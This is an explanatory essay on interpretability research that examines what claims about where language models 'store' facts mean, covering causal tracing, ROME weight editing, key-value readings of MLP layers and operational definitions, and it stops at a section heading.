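# What "stored", "localized", "site" and "recall" mean in claims about where neural networks keep knowledge

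## Facts, weights and activations, and what an operational definition is

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict how a text continues by training on a very large body of text, and it learns facts in the process. Given the words "The Space Needle is in downtown", GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion adjustable numbers that OpenAI released in 2019, continues with "Seattle", although no programmer entered that fact. Nothing in the network looks like an encyclopedia entry, so researchers have to search for the fact by experiment. They describe their findings in terms borrowed from filing and memory, saying that the model stores the fact in certain layers, that the knowledge is localized, or that an experiment has found the site of recall.

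Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, began with the question "Where does a large language model store its facts?" This question can mean several things. Someone who hopes to correct the model wants to know which of its numbers would have to change for it to put the Space Needle in another city. Someone who follows the model through a single sentence may want to know at which step the sentence starts leading to Seattle rather than Boston. One could also ask at what step an observer could first read "Seattle" off the model's internal state, whether or not that information affects the output, or which numbers training changed when the model first learned the fact. These questions can have different answers, and for some of them the answer may not be a small place in the model. Meng and colleagues combine two of them when they write that facts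 correspond to "a localized computation that can be directly edited". A computation happens while the model runs, but editing changes the fixed numbers that the computation uses.

### What happens to a prompt

GPT-2 XL is a transformer, the design behind most current language models. It first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a starting vector (a list of numbers) for each. The vectors then pass through 48 layers, and in every layer two components add something to each token's vector. Attention computes its contribution from the vectors at several positions, and so carries information from one token to another; in models of the GPT type it carries information only forward, from earlier tokens to later ones. The MLP layer (short for multi-layer perceptron, also called the feed-forward layer) works on each token's vector separately. For token *i* and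 layer *l*, Meng and colleagues give this formula:

$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

Here *h* is the token's vector, *a* is what attention adds and *m* is what the MLP layer adds. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, unroll the formula: after any given layer, the vector equals the starting vector plus everything that all the components up to that point have added. Interpretability researchers, who study how such networks work inside, call this running sum the residual stream. After the last layer the model converts the vector at the prompt's final token into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and "Seattle" ought to come out high.

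In "The Space Needle is in downtown", attention can bring information from "Space" to the token "Needle", so that the vector there represents a tower and not a sewing tool. The MLP layers at that position can then add whatever the network retains about the tower. The vectors at "Needle" depend only on that token and the ones before it, so they are the same whether the sentence goes on to the tower's city, its height or its architect. Any information about Seattle in them was therefore added without using the relation. For the network to give the right answer at "downtown", attention must at some layer carry information about the tower from the earlier tokens, because no other component moves information between positions.

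The MLP layer's contribution has a formula of its own:

$$m = W_{\text{out}}\,\sigma(W_{\text{in}}\,x)$$

Here *x* is the token's vector after attention has added its output and the result has been rescaled, and σ is a simple nonlinear function. The two matrices marked *W* are weights. Training sets their values, which are then the same for every input. The vectors *h*, *a*, *x* and *m* are activations, which the model computes anew for each input. If the Eiffel Tower replaces the Space Needle in the sentence, the activations change from that point on, but the weights stay the same.

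Only the weights persist from one prompt to the next, so whatever lets the model produce "Seattle" on a later prompt must be in them. Experiments on activations give only indirect evidence about which weights are responsible. After fifteen layers, the vector at "Needle" is a sum with contributions from fifteen attention layers and fifteen MLP layers, so showing that this vector matters to the answer does not single out any of the matrices that produced it.

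Meng and colleagues recognized the gap between activations and weights and organized their paper around it. They first used causal tracing, which corrupts the subject in a prompt and measures how much restoring a chosen activation recovers the correct answer. Then, because they "also wish to understand how facts are stored in weights", they turned to rank-one editing, a calculated change to a single weight matrix. They were less careful to keep the vocabulary separate. Their central hypothesis, which they state before editing any weights, uses "storage" for a conclusion drawn from activations: "Based on causal traces, we posit a specific mechanism for storage".

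### A fact as a triple

Researchers, including Meng and colleagues, usually write a fact as a triple (*s*, *r*, *o*) of subject, relation and object, such as (Space Needle, located in, Seattle). A triple doesn't specify any wording, so experimenters have to turn it into at least one prompt before they can test a language model on it. A result may hold for that prompt alone, for a set of paraphrases, or also for consequences of the fact, such as which state the tower is in. These claims differ greatly in strength, and "the model has the fact" could mean any of them.

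Most experiments on locating and editing facts use CounterFact, a dataset of 21,919 records that Meng and colleagues built to test edits. Each record takes a true triple from ParaRel, an earlier collection of facts with hand-written prompt templates, and pairs it with a false object that the same relation could take. For the location of the Space Needle, the false object might be Paris instead of Seattle. Each record also has one prompt for the edit, two paraphrases of that prompt, and ten "neighbourhood" prompts about other subjects that share the true object. These test for side effects, since an edit that places the Space Needle in Paris should not change the model's answers about other things in Seattle.

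Under the basic score, an edit succeeds on a record if the model afterwards gives the false object a higher probability than the true one. GPT-2 XL already met that standard on 22.2% of the records before it was edited, so it may not have contained those facts in the first place.

For causal tracing, Meng and colleagues used a narrower set. They had GPT-2 XL continue CounterFact prompts, always taking the most likely next token, and kept the texts in which the correct object appeared before any other capitalized word. They drew 1,000 of these at random and describe them as facts "known by" the model, so "known" here means that a fact passed this selection procedure. On average, the model gave the correct object's token a probability of 27.0%. A person who knew an answer would be more confident than that, but the model's probability is spread over every token that could come next, including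 ones that start a different kind of true sentence.

### Defining a word by a measurement

An operational definition defines a term by the procedure for measuring it. The idea comes from physics. In *The Logic of Modern Physics*, Bridgman (1927) put it in its most drastic form: "we mean by any concept nothing more than a set of operations". Bridgman had practical reasons to care. His experiments on matter reached pressures at which every existing gauge broke down, so he had to work out new ways of measuring pressure as he went (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Operationalism*, 2009).

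Bridgman's main example was length. To measure a house, you lay a rod along it end over end. To measure a large piece of land, a surveyor sights along beams of light, and so has to assume that light travels in straight lines and that Euclid's geometry holds for it. Bridgman thought these were two concepts that strictly should have two names. People use one name because nobody has detected a difference between the results where both procedures apply.

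When a streetcar moves fast, "the length of the streetcar" can mean two different numbers, depending on how it is measured. A passenger who boards the moving car and measures it with a metre stick gets, as far as anyone could tell, the same length as when the car stands still. In Einstein's procedure, observers on the ground use synchronized clocks to note where the two ends are at the same instant, and the length they get depends on the car's speed.

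Interpretability researchers have raised much the same concern about their own terms. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that "mechanism", "feature" and "circuit" refer to different quantities and different interventions in different papers, which makes the results hard to compare. Their example is refusal, where a model declines a request. If a researcher can predict from a layer's activations whether the model will refuse, then refusal is decodable from that layer. But this doesn't show that the layer computes refusal, or that changing its activations would change what the model does. The same caution applies to facts, such as when a researcher can decode "Seattle" from a layer.

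The standard objection to Bridgman is that his rule puts no limit on the number of concepts. The philosopher Carl Hempel, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, foresaw "a proliferation of concepts of length, of temperature" and of everything else, whereas science aims for a simple and unified account. *KnowledgeDebugger* (Benz, Stöpler and colleagues, 2026) reports causal tracing in GPT-2 XL on two wordings of the same fact. The tracing pointed to layer 18 for "The Space Needle is located in downtown" and layer 14 for "You can find the Space Needle in downtown". Under the strict rule, a new prompt is a new operation, so each wording defines its own concept of "site" and there is no discrepancy to explain. That can't be right, because the discrepancy is the interesting result. Bridgman's own practice was better than the strict rule. He asked whether it matters how one jumps onto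 the streetcar, stick in hand, and replied that only experiment can settle it. It seems not to matter for streetcars, but the wording of the prompt did matter in this case.

Donald Gillies made a different point, which the encyclopedia also reports: if a procedure defines a term, it is automatically a valid measure of that term, so nobody can ask whether it is valid. Yet researchers do criticize their procedures. *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* (2026), for example, lists causal tracing among methods that often have low precision. That criticism makes sense only if a fact's location is something more than whatever causal tracing returns.

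In 1938 Bridgman conceded that his formula was "obviously going too far when taken out of context". A more modest version survived. On the philosopher Uljana Feest's reading, psychologists who offered operational definitions were specifying, partially and provisionally, how they used a term, by stating which evidence they would count. It seems right to treat "stored" and "site" the same way. The measurement shows what a given paper has established, and whether the word means more than that remains open. Joshi and colleagues similarly allow for error by separating the estimand, the quantity that would answer the question, from the estimator, the procedure that approximates it.

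Psychologists developed the idea of construct validity for personality tests, to ask whether a test measures what it is named for. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, imagine a test whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. The correlation is enough to support a claim about sweat, but a claim that the test measures proneness to anxiety needs evidence from elsewhere, because the test might equally measure academic ambition. Researchers could check whether the scores rise with friends' ratings of how tense a person is, and whether they are unrelated to social class and choice of career, as they should be if the test does not measure ambition.

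Causal tracing is in the same position as that test. The measurement alone supports the claim that restoring an activation raised the probability of "Seattle" by a certain number of points. To claim that the fact is stored there, a researcher needs further evidence, for instance that changing the weights at that place changes the fact, or that the same place turns up under a paraphrase. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), which applies construct validity to language model benchmarks, includes the requirement that a test's findings correlate with tests for similar phenomena, and only with those.

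Failing such a check does not always count against the measurement. Cronbach and Meehl recall that people first trusted the thermometer because it roughly agreed with what felt hot to the touch. It then proved so much more regular than touch that it replaced touch as the standard. A measurement could similarly replace the ordinary sense of "store", which researchers borrowed from physical storage such as cupboards and libraries and which may not suit a network of this kind very well.

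Four words carry most of the claims about where models keep facts, and these are the measurements that usually stand behind them:

- "Site": how far the right answer's probability rises when an experimenter spoils the subject and then restores the activations at one token position and range of layers.
- "Stored": whether a deliberate change to chosen weights changes the answer, by some stated score.
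- "Recall": whether the right object comes out as the model's likeliest continuation of a prompt.
- "Localized": whether one small part of the model stands out from the rest when researchers read the fact from it, intervene on it or edit it.

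## Site: what causal tracing measures

Causal tracing runs one prompt through a model three times and compares the probability of the right answer across the runs. Meng and colleagues adapted it from causal mediation analysis, a statistical method for estimating how much of a cause's effect passes through a particular intermediate step. They use "site" to mean a token position and range of layers where restoring an undamaged activation recovers much of the right answer's lost probability.

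### The three runs

In the clean run, GPT-2 XL processes "The Space Needle is in downtown" as usual. The experimenter saves the vector at every token after every layer and notes the probability of "Seattle".

In the corrupted run, the experimenter adds random noise to the starting vectors of the subject's tokens, before the first layer. The noise has three times the spread of the starting vectors, so little information about the Space Needle remains. The experimenter leaves the words "is in downtown" unchanged, so the model still has the context to predict a city's name, but it has lost most of the information about which city. Meng and colleagues repeated this run ten times for each prompt, with new noise each time.

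The restoration run starts from the same kind of noisy vectors. At one token and layer, the experimenter replaces the vector with the one saved from the clean run, then lets the model finish without further changes. GPT-2 XL splits "Needle" into "Need" and "le", so the prompt has seven tokens. With 48 layers, that gives 336 places to test, each in a separate run.

Write $P[o]$ for the probability of the correct object in the clean run and $P_*[o]$ for its probability in the corrupted run. The total effect is what the noise cost:

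$$\text{TE} = P[o] - P_*[o]$$

The indirect effect, or tracing effect, of the vector at token *i* and layer *l* is what restoring that vector wins back:

$$\text{IE} = P_{*,\ \text{clean}\ h_i^{(l)}}[o] - P_*[o]$$

Facts differ widely in how much probability there is to lose. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, therefore divide the indirect effect by the total effect. On their scale, 0 means the restoration did nothing and 1 means it brought back all the lost probability.

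They give two of the three numbers needed for the Space Needle, using GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers. After "The Space Needle is in the city of", GPT-J gave "Seattle" a probability of 0.923, and noise on the subject cut this to 0.001. Suppose that restoring some activation then raised it to 0.600. (This last figure is invented for the sake of the arithmetic.) The fractional effect would be

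$$\frac{0.600 - 0.001}{0.923 - 0.001} = \frac{0.599}{0.922} \approx 0.65$$

so the restoration would have recovered about 65% of what the noise destroyed.

Most facts are less clear-cut than this one. Over the 1,000 statements that Meng and colleagues traced in GPT-2 XL, noise reduced the average probability of the correct object from 27.0% to 8.47%, an average total effect of 18.6 percentage points. The strongest effect at the subject came from the vector at its last token after layer 15. Restoring it recovered 8.7 points on average, or nearly half of the total. (An appendix to the paper gives the restored probability there as 15.0%, which would be an effect of only 6.5 points, so the two figures don't quite agree.)

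### The early site and the late site

The large effects form two clusters. The late site is in the last layers at the last token of the prompt, and it is expected. The model computes its prediction from the vector at that token after the final layer, so restoring that vector fully restores the clean prediction for any fact. The early site is in the middle layers at the last token of the subject. Meng and colleagues present the early site as a discovery, since the procedure doesn't guarantee it.

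The peak's position makes sense given how information moves through the network. The vector at "le" gathers information about the tower layer by layer, so restoring a clean vector at layer 15 brings back much more of it than restoring one at layer 1. Restoring the vector at layer 40 may be too late, because attention has probably already copied most of the subject's information from noisy vectors to the end of the prompt. The peak falls in between. It marks a stage in the movement of information, and there need not be anything special about layer 15 itself.

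Meng and colleagues also tested which kind of component was responsible by restoring only what the MLP layers had added to a token's vector, or only what attention had added. Restoring one layer's addition usually had a negligible effect, so they restored ten adjacent layers at a time. At the last subject token, the MLP layers' effect peaked at 6.6 points and attention's at 1.6. Attention mattered more at the last token of the prompt, where restoring ten attention layers centred on layer 32 recovered about 8 points.

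A further test cut the MLP layers out of the path. The experimenters first recorded each MLP layer's output at the last subject token in the corrupted run. They then restored a clean vector at that token, as before, but forced the later MLP layers there to output the recorded values. With the MLP layers severed this way, restoring the vector at a low layer lost its effect, while restoring it at a higher layer worked nearly as well as before. Severing attention did not produce this difference between low and higher layers.

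The natural reading is that a clean vector from a low layer identifies the subject but does not yet carry the answer, which the MLP layers in the middle of the network have to add. This is the closest tracing comes to showing what a component does. However, a severed MLP layer still adds the output it computed from the noisy subject, which could steer the model towards some other city. Part of the lost effect may therefore come from this wrong information rather than from the absence of the right information.

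### What a map of sites leaves out

Researchers often describe causal tracing as a search for stored facts. An appendix to *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (2025) introduces it as a way to "identify where facts are stored within a network". The appendix later describes the result as showing which parts of the representation are sufficient to retrieve the correct output. Only the second description matches the measurement, because the experimenter restores activations and does not change the weights.

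Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) also point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that an activation copied from the clean run already reflects that run's computation in every earlier layer. If the decisive step happened at layer 6, restoring the vector at layer 15 would still help, as long as attention had not finished moving its information to later tokens.

Averaging also hides variation between facts. When Meng and colleagues looked at each statement separately, they could usually find a run of ten MLP layers that nearly restored the original prediction. The best run for each statement brought the probability to 23.6% on average, close to the clean 27.0%, while the best fixed position, used for every statement, brought it to only 15.0%. Some of this gap is due to chance, since the highest of many noisy measurements tends to be too high, but a good part of it must come from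 differences in where the facts' sites lie. Some exceptions make sense to a human reader. For the Tokyo headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric, the decisive token was in "Mitsubishi", and "Electric" hardly mattered. For the maker of Windows Media Player, it was "Windows". Other maps were faint everywhere, in at least one case because the model seemed to be guessing.

Hase and colleagues found a similar spread among 652 facts in GPT-J. For many, the effect peaked at layers 1–3 or 16–20, outside layers 4–9, which two popular editing methods change. They called a fact's effects concentrated if no more than three other layers reached half the peak's height, and only 74 of the 652 facts qualified. That count probably makes the effects look more diffuse than they are, because the experimenters restored five layers at a time. A single decisive layer would therefore raise the readings at five neighbouring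 layers, the peak and four others, when the definition allows only three others.

The restoration windows also make the results harder to interpret. When Meng and colleagues report that the MLP effect peaks at layer 17, that figure comes from restoring layers 13 to 22 together, more than a fifth of the network. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, restored the MLP layers of GPT-2 XL one at a time and added up the effects of neighbouring layers. For windows of three, five and ten layers, restoring the layers together gave a peak 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as high as the sum. Restoring single layers produced only a weak peak, around layer 15. The windowed result doesn't show whether the extra effect arises because several layers jointly give "Seattle" a boost that none of them can give alone, or because a block of clean layers keeps out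 corrupted information that would otherwise enter between them.

Using a window can itself move a peak, because windows near the bottom of the network are cut short. With a ten-layer window in GPT-J, the reading for layer 1 comes from restoring layers 1–5, and the reading for layer 5 from restoring layers 1–10. Restoring more layers generally has a larger effect, so window size alone favours layer 5 over layers 1–4. When Hase and colleagues made the windows smaller, peaks that had clustered at layer 5 moved towards layer 1, and a matching cluster at layer 24 moved towards layer 28.

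### Restoring and removing

Restoring an activation in a corrupted run tests whether it is sufficient to bring the answer back. An experimenter can also damage one activation in an otherwise clean run to test whether it is necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda use two simple logical circuits to show why these tests don't find the same thing.

The same fact can look localized or not depending on whether an experiment restores layers or removes them. Suppose either of two groups of MLP layers can supply "Seattle" without the other. Restoring either group brings the answer back, so a tracing map shows two sites. Removing only one group leaves the answer intact, so a researcher who relied on removal would find no site. If producing the answer instead requires both groups, restoring only one fails because the other is still corrupted, but removing either one destroys the answer.

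Real networks seem to contain both arrangements. Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup attention heads (a head is one of the parallel units in an attention layer), which contribute little until another head fails and then take over part of its job. In one study the backups compensated for about 70% of the lost effect. Removal experiments therefore tend to understate how much a component normally does. Restoration experiments are biased towards components at the end of a chain. In Heimersheim and Nanda's toy example, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and one neuron responds to the combination. Restoring only the neuron brings back "Prize", but restoring only the head does not, although the answer depends on both.

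Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, traced facts in 17 models, using 100 facts that each model answered correctly. In the GPT and LLaMA models, the results resembled those of Meng and colleagues: early MLP layers had large restoration effects at the last subject token, and severing them removed much of the effect. In Qwen models, and in a DeepSeek model built on Qwen, the largest early effects came from attention, but severing those attention layers changed little.

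Choe and colleagues concluded that the severing had failed to suppress attention properly. They then set attention's output to zero over five consecutive layers, and this harsher test did point to early attention. But it also used a different outcome measure, the number of the model's 50 most likely tokens that were close in meaning to words that occur with the subject on Wikipedia. It therefore measured what the model associates with the subject in general rather than one correct answer. Their explanation may be right, but a second route to the answer would also make restoration look important and severing look harmless.

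*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook-style account of deep learning theory, recommends combining restoration with removal and adding a control in which the experimenter restores an unrelated activation. The control seems especially worthwhile because placing a clean vector among corrupted ones creates a combination that never occurs in ordinary use. The control would show how much the answer improves when the restored vector has nothing to do with the fact.

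### Changing the corruption, the score or the sentence

Causal tracing can corrupt the subject of a prompt by adding noise to it or by replacing it with another subject, so that "The Eiffel Tower is in" becomes "The Colosseum is in". Zhang and Nanda compared the two methods on 145 pairs of factual prompts in GPT-2 XL, restoring five MLP layers at a time at the last subject token. Noise produced a clear peak around layer 16, but the peak hardly stood out when subjects were swapped. Across window sizes, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with swapped subjects.

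Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise damages more than the information about the subject, because a model never sees noised vectors in training. Their evidence is from another task, in which GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with "Mary". Certain attention heads do this by attending to the right name and copying it. On clean sentences, those heads gave "Mary" 0.58 of their attention on average. When noise was added to the second "John", they gave 0.26 to one name and 0.21 to the other. Restoring the heads that steer the copying brought the model's performance back completely when Zhang and Nanda had corrupted the sentence by swapping a name, but only about halfway when they had used noise. So the noise had disrupted part of the copying mechanism as well as hiding the name.

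That doesn't make the early site an illusion, and Zhang and Nanda don't say that it is. For some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J, swapping gave the sharper peak. The two corruptions also test for different things. The Colosseum, like the Eiffel Tower, is a famous landmark in a European capital, so anything the model works out from that description is the same in both runs, and restoring it doesn't help recover the right answer. A swapped subject also gives the corrupted run a definite wrong answer, Rome, which the restored vector has to outweigh. For both reasons, we should perhaps expect a lower peak. A traced site is always relative to the contrast between the clean and corrupted runs. Heimersheim and Nanda note that comparing "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "The Colosseum is in the country of" would find the part of the model that selects which attribute to give, which is different from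 the part that handles the landmark.

The amount of noise also matters. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that with slightly less noise than Meng and colleagues used, the model can sometimes answer correctly despite the corruption, leaving little to restore.

The choice of score can move the site from one token to another. Zhang and Nanda scored the same restorations by the probability of the correct answer and by the logit difference. A logit is the raw score a model gives a token before it converts all the scores into probabilities, and the logit difference here is the score of "Paris" minus the score of "Rome". They added up the effects over all layers at the last subject token and divided by the sum for the tokens in the middle of the subject:

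| Corruption | Scored by probability | Scored by logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped subject | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

The last subject token has the larger total in three of the four cases, and the middle tokens have the larger total in the fourth, which uses noise and the logit difference. A change of scale can therefore reverse the ranking, which is a little worrying because causal tracing is best known for the claim that facts have a site at the last subject token.

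The arithmetic of probabilities explains some of this. Raising "Seattle" from 0.1% to 1% takes about the same change in its score relative to all the alternatives as raising it from 50% to 91%. Measured in probability, the first rise is 0.9 percentage points and the second is 41, so this measure favours restorations that are almost enough to determine the answer by themselves. Probability also barely reflects the effect of components that work against the right answer. In the Space Needle example, the probability of "Seattle" is already only 0.1% in the corrupted run, so restoring a harmful component could lower it by at most 0.1 percentage points. Zhang and Nanda recommend the logit difference for this reason.

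The wording of the prompt has a smaller effect, but one that is harder to dismiss. Besides their two Space Needle prompts, Benz and colleagues traced three about the Eiffel Tower in GPT-2 XL. The peak was at layer 16 for "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", at layer 12 for "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and at layer 20 for "The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in". These are case studies of a few prompts. Benz and colleagues say the results tended to fall in a similar region of the model, and they doubt only that tracing can single out one layer.

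The prompts that peaked at layers 16 and 20 both begin "The Eiffel Tower". Later words cannot affect earlier vectors, so the clean vectors for the tower's name are the same in both, and nothing the model adds at the subject can explain the four-layer difference. Unless the difference comes from the random noise, it must come from the rest of the sentence, which determines when and how later tokens use information from the subject. This result would be very odd if "site" meant the place where the model keeps the fact, but a stage in a computation can easily shift with the sentence.

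### Agreement between methods and models

The broad pattern has nevertheless held up well. Meng and colleagues found it again in GPT-J and the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX. They also found it with noise drawn from other distributions, although the effects were smaller. When they also added noise to the token after the subject, the early site stayed at the last subject token, which rules out the possibility that tracing simply picks out the last corrupted token.

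Other groups have since found much the same pattern. *Promote, Suppress, Iterate* (2025) used questions with several correct answers and found that early MLP layers dominated at the subject, while attention peaked in the middle layers at the last token. *Too Late to Recall* (2025) used attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of restoring an activation instead of running every restoration. It reports an early and a late site in every language model tested, with both attention and MLP layers contributing to each.

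*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Park and Jo, 2026) has the most thorough comparison of methods. A masked diffusion model fills in blanks using the words on both sides, instead of writing from left to right, so facts might not pass through it in the same way. Park and Jo traced two such models, LLaDA and Dream, and two conventional ones, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. All four had an early site, mainly in the MLP layers at the last subject token, and a late one where attention dominated. Park and Jo then sorted the facts by each model's confidence. The early site was strongest for the most confident third but stayed in the same region throughout. Its strength varied much more between models. In the top third, the peak recovery was 86% of the lost probability in Llama 3 and 31% in LLaDA.

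Park and Jo repeated the localization for LLaDA and Dream with a gradient-based attribution score and with a knockout, which tests necessity by setting the outputs of ten MLP layers to zero in a clean run. Across the layers, the rank correlation with causal tracing was 0.90 and 0.98 for attribution, and 0.95 and 0.98 for the knockout. This is the best available reply to the worry about sufficiency and necessity, since on average the layers that help most when restored are also the ones whose removal does the most damage. However, each curve combines hundreds of facts, and neighbouring ten-layer windows share nine of their layers, which smooths the curves and makes a high correlation easier to reach. The methods could therefore still disagree about an individual fact, such as the one about the Space Needle.

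*Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) also examines LLaDA, but hides the subject behind mask tokens instead of adding noise. Restoring the MLP outputs at the subject in layers 0–8 recovered nearly as much as restoring them in every layer (0.917 against 0.967). The region is again early and mostly MLP. Attention in the first layer also matters. Restoring it together with the MLP outputs in layers 1–8 recovered as much as restoring the whole early block, and restoring either part alone recovered less.

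The newer results are least settled on the role of attention. Choe and colleagues found that early attention outweighed the MLP layers in Qwen models, including one with 1.5 billion parameters. Park and Jo found that early attention made only a secondary contribution in a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters. The difference could be due to model size or to details of the two procedures.

The early site can also disappear. *Too Late to Recall* covers LLaVA-style models, which researchers build by training an existing language model to accept images. When the subject was shown in a picture instead of named in writing, only the late site was active, even though the underlying language model had both sites when given text.

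## Stored: what the weights retain

Causal tracing does not change the weights, so a traced site is at most indirect evidence of where a model keeps a fact. "Stored" should refer to the weights, and researchers use it to make at least four different claims about them.

The weakest claim is that the weights *retain* something that makes the answer possible. This is true of almost any right answer, since only the weights persist from one prompt to the next. The claim doesn't specify where in the weights that something is. A stronger claim is that a particular matrix *holds* the association, so that a vector representing the Space Needle works as a key and the matrix returns Seattle as the value. Some researchers mean only that a matrix is *writable*, so editing it could put the fact there, whether or not it was there before. Others call a fact stored because it is *extractable*, meaning that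 some prompt or probe (a small classifier trained on the model's activations) can get it out of the model.

### Keys and values in an MLP layer

Much of the case for saying that a matrix holds facts comes from Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*. They start from the formula for an MLP layer, $m = W_{\text{out}}\,\sigma(W_{\text{in}}\,x)$. If $k_i$ is the *i*-th row of the first matrix and $v_i$ the *i*-th column of the second, the same formula reads

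$$m = \sum_i \sigma(k_i \cdot x)\, v_i$$

The layer compares its input with every key, and the better the match, the more of the paired value it adds to its output. Geva and colleagues call each pair a memory.

So far this is only algebra. It applies to every MLP layer, including one with random weights that has never seen any text. *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022) extends the point to any linear layer that gradient descent has trained. Each training step adds to the matrix the product of an input $x_t$ and an error signal $e_t$, so the trained layer computes

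$$Wx = W_0x + \sum_t e_t\,(x_t \cdot x)$$

where $W_0$ is the matrix before training. These are keys and values again, with the training inputs as the keys, and the matrices inside attention layers fit the formula as well. The key-value form therefore can't be evidence that MLP layers in particular hold facts. That evidence has to come from what the keys respond to and what the values contain.

Geva and colleagues studied a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles, with 4,096 keys per layer. They sampled ten keys from each layer, found the 25 pieces of training text that activated each key most strongly, and asked graduate students to look for patterns in them. The students found at least one for every sampled key. A key in layer 1 responded to text ending in "substitutes", one in layer 10 to statements that something is part of something else, and one in layer 16 to text about television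 shows. All three patterns are kinds of text rather than specific combinations of a subject, a relation and an object.

The researchers interpreted each value by converting it into a ranking of the whole vocabulary and comparing the top word with the word that came next in the key's strongest example. The two almost never agreed in layers 1–10, and agreement rose to about 3.5% in the upper layers. Chance agreement would be 0.0004%, so the upper layers clearly contain some direct predictions, but most memories showed no match. Geva and colleagues note that lower layers may represent words differently, in which case this conversion would miss what their values contain. A typical input also activated hundreds of memories per layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top word was not the top word of any of its memories. Because a layer's contribution is usually a blend, it is hard to point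 to the entry for Seattle. Researchers have nevertheless since looked for "knowledge neurons", single units tied to particular facts.

The interpretation is still in use. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses the same formula and calls the layer a knowledge retrieval module, though only as "one interpretation".

### The rank-one edit

Meng and colleagues use the words "key" and "value" differently. Their key is the whole vector $k = \sigma(W_{\text{in}}\,x)$, an activation that the model computes from the subject, and their memory is the whole matrix $W_{\text{out}}$, which turns the key into a value. They borrow this idea from the linear associative memories of the 1970s. One matrix $W$ stores many pairs superimposed, fitting $Wk \approx v$ as closely as possible across all of them, so no single row holds the pair for the Space Needle.

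Their editing method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), adds one pair to such a matrix. To move the Space Needle to Paris, the editor first needs a key $k_*$. The program puts the words "Space Needle" after 50 short random texts, records the key at the last subject token each time, and takes the average. Next comes the value $v_*$. The program replaces the MLP layer's output at that token with a trial vector and adjusts the vector until the model predicts "Paris", with a penalty if its continuations of "Space Needle is a" change much. No weights have changed yet. The last step is a formula:

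$$\hat W = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^T, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^T k_*}$$

The matrix $C = KK^T$, where the columns of $K$ are the keys already in use, records which directions those keys occupy. Meng and colleagues estimate $C$ from a sample of Wikipedia. The term added to the weight matrix is the product of one column and one row, which is what "rank one" means, and it generally changes every weight in that matrix a little.

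Two dimensions are enough to see how it works. Suppose that the first number in a value pushes the model towards "Seattle" and the second towards "Paris". Let the Space Needle's key be $(1,0)$ and the Eiffel Tower's $(1,1)$. The matrix

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

sends the first key to $(1,0)$, Seattle, and the second to $(0,1)$, Paris. The edit should send $k_* = (1,0)$ to $v_* = (0,1)$. With these two keys,

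$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad C^{-1}k_* = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The denominator of $\Lambda$ is 1, and $\Lambda$ itself is $(0,1) - (1,0) = (-1,1)$. So

$$\hat W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} -1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The new matrix sends the Space Needle's key to $(0,1)$ and still sends the Eiffel Tower's key to $(0,1)$. The factor $C^{-1}$ keeps the Eiffel Tower's value unchanged. Without it, the Space Needle's value would still change, but the Eiffel Tower's would become $(-1,2)$. A real layer has far more keys in use than dimensions, so $C^{-1}$ only approximately preserves the values of the other keys.

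Now start from a matrix of zeros, which returns nothing for either tower. The same formula gives

$$\hat W = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

and this matrix also sends $(1,0)$ to $(0,1)$. The edit went through although there was no old association to replace. It always goes through. Multiplying out the formula gives $\hat Wk_* = Wk_* + (v_* - Wk_*) = v_*$, whatever $W$ was. The only danger is a denominator of zero, and that can't happen for a nonzero key as long as $C$ has an inverse. Solving the equation at layer 17 therefore gives no information about whether layer 17 held "Seattle" beforehand. To find that out, an experimenter would have to do something else, such as remove weights and see whether the fact disappears.

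The equation doesn't guarantee that the model will answer "Paris". The later layers also have to turn the new value into the new answer, and there may be no value that makes them do so. If the editor picks a layer near the top of the network, attention may already have carried "Seattle" to the end of the prompt. Even if the editor picks an early layer, later ones could add "Seattle" back. The edit also has to work on prompts other than the one used to find $v_*$. This requires that the Space Needle produce nearly the same key in other sentences, and that other Seattle landmarks produce different keys.

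ROME's scores suggest that one layer of GPT-2 XL is highly writable. After single edits to that layer, the model preferred the false object on essentially all of 7,500 CounterFact records and on 96.4% of paraphrases. It still preferred the true object on 75.4% of prompts about neighbouring subjects, compared with 78.1% before editing.

### Could any middle layer do?

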